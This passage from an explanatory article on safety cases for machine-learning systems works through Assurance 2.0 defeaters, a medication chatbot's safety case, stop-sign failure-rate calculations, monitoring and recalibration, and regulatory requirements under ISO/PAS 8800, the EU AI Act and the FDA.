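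The argument is easy to overlook because the evidence seems self-explanatory. Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, therefore separates a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. They illustrate the difference with the US Army Air Force's decision about where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines. A chatbot company that judges safety by counting complaints could make the same mistake, because a patient who took a wrong dose may never learn that the chatbot was at fault.

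Safety engineers call a counter-argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as other pharmacists marking the same 200 answers and finding only 180 right. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false, such as the company's own staff having written the 200 questions.

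In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt if it is too small to matter. The framework also requires each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are true. This usually requires a side-claim, which is an extra claim that the smaller claims leave nothing out.

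### A safety case for a chatbot that warns patients

One example is a chatbot that answers patients' questions about missed tablets. When its confidence is low, it instead warns the patient and offers a call to a pharmacist. The main claim of its safety case is that no more than 2 in 1,000 questions end with a patient following wrong advice from the chatbot. Seven smaller claims support this one.

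| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company has defined the operating scope: adults who ask in English about one missed dose of a listed drug | A review of hazards with pharmacists, and a sample of real questions | Parents use the chatbot for their children |
| 2. The confidence estimates are valid within that scope | Pharmacists' marks on a random sample of answers not used for recalibration | The sample is older than the current model |
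| 3. The chatbot catches questions outside the scope | Checks of the drug's name and the patient's age, tested with unsuitable questions | Real unsuitable questions are harder to spot than the test ones |
| 4. The rule for answering or referring is sound | Estimates of the harm from errors and from handovers | The estimates assume that a pharmacist answers at night |
| 5. Patients understand the warning and act on it | A trial that records whom patients call and what they take | The volunteers had not really missed a tablet |
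| 6. Claims 2 to 5 hold for each group of patients | Separate results by age, language and disability | Some groups are too small to test |
| 7. The company detects drift and responds in time | Monthly checks with limits that trigger action | The model's supplier changes it between checks |

Patients could still come to harm even if all seven claims were true, for example if the pharmacist gives wrong advice. This possibility is a defeater for the side-claim that the list is complete. The company could add an eighth claim about the pharmacy service, backed by its own records of errors.

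A narrow scope makes the other claims easier to support but sends more people elsewhere. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expects that many applications will need limits on what the system has to do before a convincing argument is possible. Burton also treats calibration as a possible safety requirement in its own right.

Any measured failure rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call the mix that a system meets in use its operational profile and include it in their reliability estimates. Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of questions wrong when patients type the drug's exact name and 6% when they describe the tablet. If 90% of test questions give the name, the measured error rate is 1.5%. If only half of patients'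 questions do, the same chatbot's error rate in use is 3.5%.

### Putting a number on unwarned failures

The Fraunhofer group that developed uncertainty wrappers has also worked out how to combine several of these claims into one number. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a component that detects stop signs in a car's camera images. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The developer must show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is at most 0.002.

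1. Testing. The developer tests the component on 100,000 images of stop signs from public streets in Germany, which is its operating scope. A component with a true miss rate of 0.002 would miss about 200 signs on average, but a lucky sample could contain fewer. To rule out luck with 99.99% confidence, the component must miss fewer than 149.
2. Use outside the scope. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails in every such case. If these cases make up 0.0005 of use, they take up a quarter of the permitted failures. The tested miss rate must then be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.
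3. Warnings. A second program estimates uncertainty and flags doubtful results. Suppose it flags 85 of 200 misses in a test. The observed rate is 42.5%, but with so few misses the developer can claim only 30% at the required confidence. The permitted miss rate rises to about 0.0021.
4. Catching use outside the scope. Suppose half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and GPS detects 99% of those. That catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, and the permitted miss rate rises to about 0.0025.
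5. Wrong labels. If 1 in 1,000 test images has a wrong label, each of these errors could hide a miss. Kläs and colleagues assume that they all do, so the permitted rate falls by 0.001 in every version of the calculation.

In symbols, the calculation before any correction for labels is

unwarned failures ≤ f(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

where f is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, o is the share of use outside the scope, d is the share of misses that the component flags, and g is the share of out-of-scope cases that it catches. The table shows the highest value of f that meets the target, and roughly how many misses in 100,000 images that allows.

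| Terms in the calculation | Highest tested rate | Misses allowed | Highest tested rate with label errors | Misses allowed with label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | Fewer than 149 | 0.0010 | Fewer than 64 |
| Plus use outside the scope | 0.0015 | About 105 | 0.0005 | About 25 |
| Plus warnings | 0.0021 | About 160 | 0.0011 | About 75 |
| Plus GPS check | 0.0025 | About 190 | 0.0015 | About 105 |

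Careful labelling can help as much as a better model. Without warnings or a GPS check, removing the label errors would allow about four times as many misses. This calculation also measures the value of warnings, which most earlier safety cases treated only in general terms.

The example has a gap at the third step. A component that missed 200 signs in 100,000 images would have an upper limit of about 0.0026 on its miss rate, so it would fail even the relaxed requirement of 0.0021. The developer would need a better component, with at most about 160 misses, and would have fewer misses on which to test the warnings. The limits on misses and on warnings also support an overall confidence of only 99.98%, rather than 99.99%, because each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

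The weakest figure is the share of use outside the scope, which depends partly on expert judgement. If it were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, out-of-scope cases alone would take up the whole target, and no test result could compensate for that without a check such as GPS. More advanced programs look for images unlike the training data. Kläs and colleagues recommend them as a final safeguard but leave them out of the calculation, because there is no representative set of out-of-scope images for measuring how many they catch.

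### Adding the user's response

In the stop-sign example, a warning counts as a success because the car can respond by slowing down. A warning to a patient does nothing unless the patient acts on it. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, which work backwards from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the chatbot, there are two such combinations. The answer can be wrong with no warning, or it can be wrong with a warning that the patient doesn't follow:

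harm = f(1 − d) + f × d × (1 − r)

Here f is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that come with a warning, and r is the share of those warnings that patients follow properly.

In a hypothetical example, the chatbot gets 1% of answers wrong and warns about 90% of them, so 0.1% of all answers are wrong with no warning. That is half the permitted 0.2%, so a safety case that counted only these errors would pass. But if patients respond properly to only 80% of the warnings, another 0.18% of answers do harm despite the warning, which brings the total to 0.28%, above the limit.

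Better detection can't close this gap by itself. If the chatbot warned about every wrong answer and patients followed 80% of the warnings, 0.2% of answers would still do harm, which only just meets the target. If it warned about 90% of wrong answers, patients would have to follow at least 89% of the warnings to meet the target.

Detecting more wrong answers can increase harm if it also produces more false alarms. Suppose the company lowers its threshold for warnings, so that the chatbot warns about 95% of wrong answers instead of 90%. The extra false alarms make patients less attentive, and they follow 80% of warnings instead of 89%. Harm rises from 0.20% to 0.24%, although tests that measure only detection would show an improvement.

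The company therefore has to run a trial to measure how often patients follow the warning, and calculate a confidence limit like the one for missed stop signs. If 180 of 200 patients follow it, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%, and the lower end misses the target. Assuming a rate without measuring it would be even less safe. In the medical experiment with randomly placed hedges, people who saw a first-person hedge on a wrong answer still got the question wrong about half the time.

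### Errors that pass from one component to the next

Many services use several models in a row, and each may treat the previous one's output as certain. Suppose a patient photographs a tablet, one model identifies the drug with 95% confidence, and a language model then answers the patient's question, with a 96% chance of being right if the drug was identified correctly. If the chatbot shows "96%", that figure leaves out the doubt about the drug. The chance that both models are right is 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%, which is below the 95% threshold used earlier, so the patient should have gone to a pharmacist. If the first model is overconfident and its "95%" is really 88%, the chance falls to about 84%.

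The better design passes on the whole list of possible drugs with their probabilities. If the only other candidate, at 5%, has the same 12-hour limit for a late dose, the advice is right for both drugs and 96% is the correct figure. If the limits differ, the system can ask the patient to read the name on the packet.

Two safety checks in a row can give less protection than their separate results suggest. If each check misses 10% of wrong answers and they fail independently, both miss only 1%. If they fail for the same reason, such as a gap in a drug database that both use, they could miss the same 10%. A developer can't tell which figure is closer to the truth by testing the checks separately, so they have to run both on the same wrong answers and count how many both miss.

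Repeated predictions create a similar problem. A car takes many images as it approaches a stop sign, and if a branch covers part of the sign, the camera may miss it in every image. Ten misses in a row would be practically impossible at a miss rate of 0.002 if the errors were independent. Burton suggests that safety requirements could limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

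### Monitoring, recalibration and withdrawal

A safety case can go out of date even if the system stays the same. In the stop-sign example, the share of uses outside the scope rises as signs and streets change. Suppose the upper limit on misses is 0.0012, there are no warnings, and the out-of-scope share starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0003 a year. The sum of the limit and the share reaches the target of 0.002 after one year, so the developer should give the safety case an expiry date or find a way to keep the out-of-scope share down.

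*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares a component's performance in use with its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if the first falls short. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. For example, the developers of an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer found a hazard during its use that they had not identified at the design stage. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a monitor that counted only right and wrong diagnoses would have recorded this as a success.

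The company needs to decide in advance what result will trigger a review. Suppose pharmacists check 400 answers a month, chosen at random from those the system gave with about 95% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, about 20 should be wrong. If the company starts a review at 30 or more errors, chance alone will trigger a review in about 2% of months. If the error rate has doubled to 10%, the company will start a review in about 96% of months.

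The company's response should depend on what has gone wrong. If wrong answers still tend to have lower confidence than right ones, the company can recalibrate with fresh labelled cases and refer more questions to pharmacists until it has checked the correction. If the errors all concern a newly approved drug, it can remove that drug from the chatbot's scope. If confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, recalibration can't help, and the company should withdraw the chatbot's dose advice and send every question to a pharmacist.

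A monthly check may be too slow for a popular service. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, a rise in errors from 5% to 10% means 500 more wrong answers every day, or 15,000 in a month. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. A company that relies on such a model can test it every day with a fixed set of questions with known answers, and suspend dose advice if the results change. It still needs the monthly sample to detect changes in what patients ask.

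### Three ways to build the argument

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method with six stages: setting the scope, defining the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. Their example also concerns road signs. The data came from Germany but the car was for British roads, so the developers had to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. They also had to repeat the tests on the car's own computer, because the compressed version of the model that runs there might be less accurate.

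*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the second approach. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers the whole system and the people around it, and addresses safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness. It also applies to general-purpose AI, which AMLAS does not yet cover. AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models.

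| | AMLAS | BIG argument | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | One machine-learning component | The whole system and its social effects | The quality of the argument for any system |
| Uncertainty in outputs | Monitoring and fallback, with no formula for combining them | Part of the technical argument | A claim can include a failure rate |
| Doubts about the argument | Written justifications at each stage | Weighs risks and trade-offs openly | Defeaters, residual doubts and, optionally, probabilities |
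| Users | Mostly left to the safety case for the wider system | Included | Covered only if someone writes a claim or defeater about them |

The approaches are compatible, and a warning system for lay users needs something from each. For a skin app, developers can use AMLAS for the image classifier, the BIG argument to ask who might misunderstand the result, and Assurance 2.0 to challenge the answers. None of these approaches measures how many patients follow a warning.

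Assurance 2.0 is particularly hard to apply to machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence needs a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they developed the approach mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody has that understanding of a large language model. A developer can still meet much of the requirement by limiting the model's role, for example by using it to identify the drug and the question but taking the dose from a checked database.

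### Confirmation bias and false precision

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the framework's founding document, acknowledges that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they typically arrive after the developer has made most of the important decisions.

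Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to safety cases for advanced AI by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that safety cases are bad for the reasoning of the people who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which people use a document merely to approve a decision already made.

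Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a safety case done badly. A proper one begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use, so it is a way of collecting evidence about risks. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. The comparison is fair, but a company is still under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

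The other reply is to require a search for counter-arguments. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) accepts that human judgement in a safety case is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, and offers defeaters as a defence. Developers can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. But people who choose their own counter-arguments may choose easy ones, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws.

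A simple calculation can also expose weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a developer claims that patients understand a warning, and the evidence is that a group of young volunteers explained it correctly. This result might have a 95% probability if the claim is true, but a 60% probability even if many older patients don't understand the warning. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.6, so someone who was 50% confident in the claim should move to 61%. Success in a trial with patients of all ages might have a 90% probability if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. That ratio is 9, so the same person should move from 50% to 90%. A developer who considers only the probability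 of success if the claim is true would prefer the test with young volunteers, even though it is weaker evidence.

Expressing confidence in a safety case as a probability can create false precision. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating such a probability, and got implausible results from all of them by slightly changing each method's own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods fail because they try to judge whether an argument is logically sound and how confident to be in it at the same time. The Assurance 2.0 framework checks the logic before assessing confidence.

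Its own early calculations also had problems. One multiplied the confidence in each claim, so seven claims at 95% each gave 70%. The other added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100%, which gave 65% for the same claims. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a seven-part fragment of a safety case and found that each part would need about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future. Oddly, both methods also give a higher result if part of the argument is deleted along with its evidence.

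Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two methods for general use in August 2025. That December, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presented a replacement that accounts for dependence between the claims, and showed that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. Bloomfield and Rushby still treat probability as secondary to logic and to the search for defeaters.

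A simpler alternative is to report how many defeaters the developer has resolved, such as "8 of 10". But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. The two unresolved defeaters could matter more than the other eight combined.

The objection is stronger for some numbers than for others. The miss rate for stop signs comes from counting errors in 100,000 images, and anyone can repeat the count. A statement such as "we are 97% confident that the list of hazards is complete" is a judgement, and the extra digit adds no information. Such judgements can help a developer find the weakest claim, but they shouldn't appear as numbers in the main claim or in anything a patient reads.

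### What standards and law require

The closest standard for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI component, including an argument for its safety and monitoring after release. It supplements ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. As Burton explains, ISO 21448 already requires a numerical criterion for acceptable risk. The stop-sign calculation is one way to show that a component meets such a criterion.

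The EU's AI Act is binding. Articles 13 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable conditions that may affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people who oversee the system understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
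- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and a statement of its accuracy in the instructions.

Under the original Act, these requirements were to apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers need to check the amended text. The three articles don't apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

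The articles also leave a gap for lay users. Article 13 requires information for "deployers", and the Act's definition of that word excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 13 therefore entitles a hospital that uses a skin app to the instructions, but not a person who uses the same app at home. The articles don't mention calibration either, so a company could report its overall accuracy correctly and still show patients confidence figures that are far too high.

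The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The law exempts certain decision-support software, but only if it is for health professionals, so a tool that gives patients treatment advice can count as a device. The FDA's guidance on AI is not binding. In a January 2025 draft, the agency recommends that developers report performance for relevant patient groups, consider whether users can understand the information they get, and plan for monitoring after release.

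Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a company can submit a plan that describes how it expects to change a device later, how it will test the changes and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Recalibration suits such a plan because the company can specify in advance which fresh cases it will use and what result the new version must reach. Without an authorised plan, the company may have to leave a known error in place while it waits for approval, or withdraw the affected advice.
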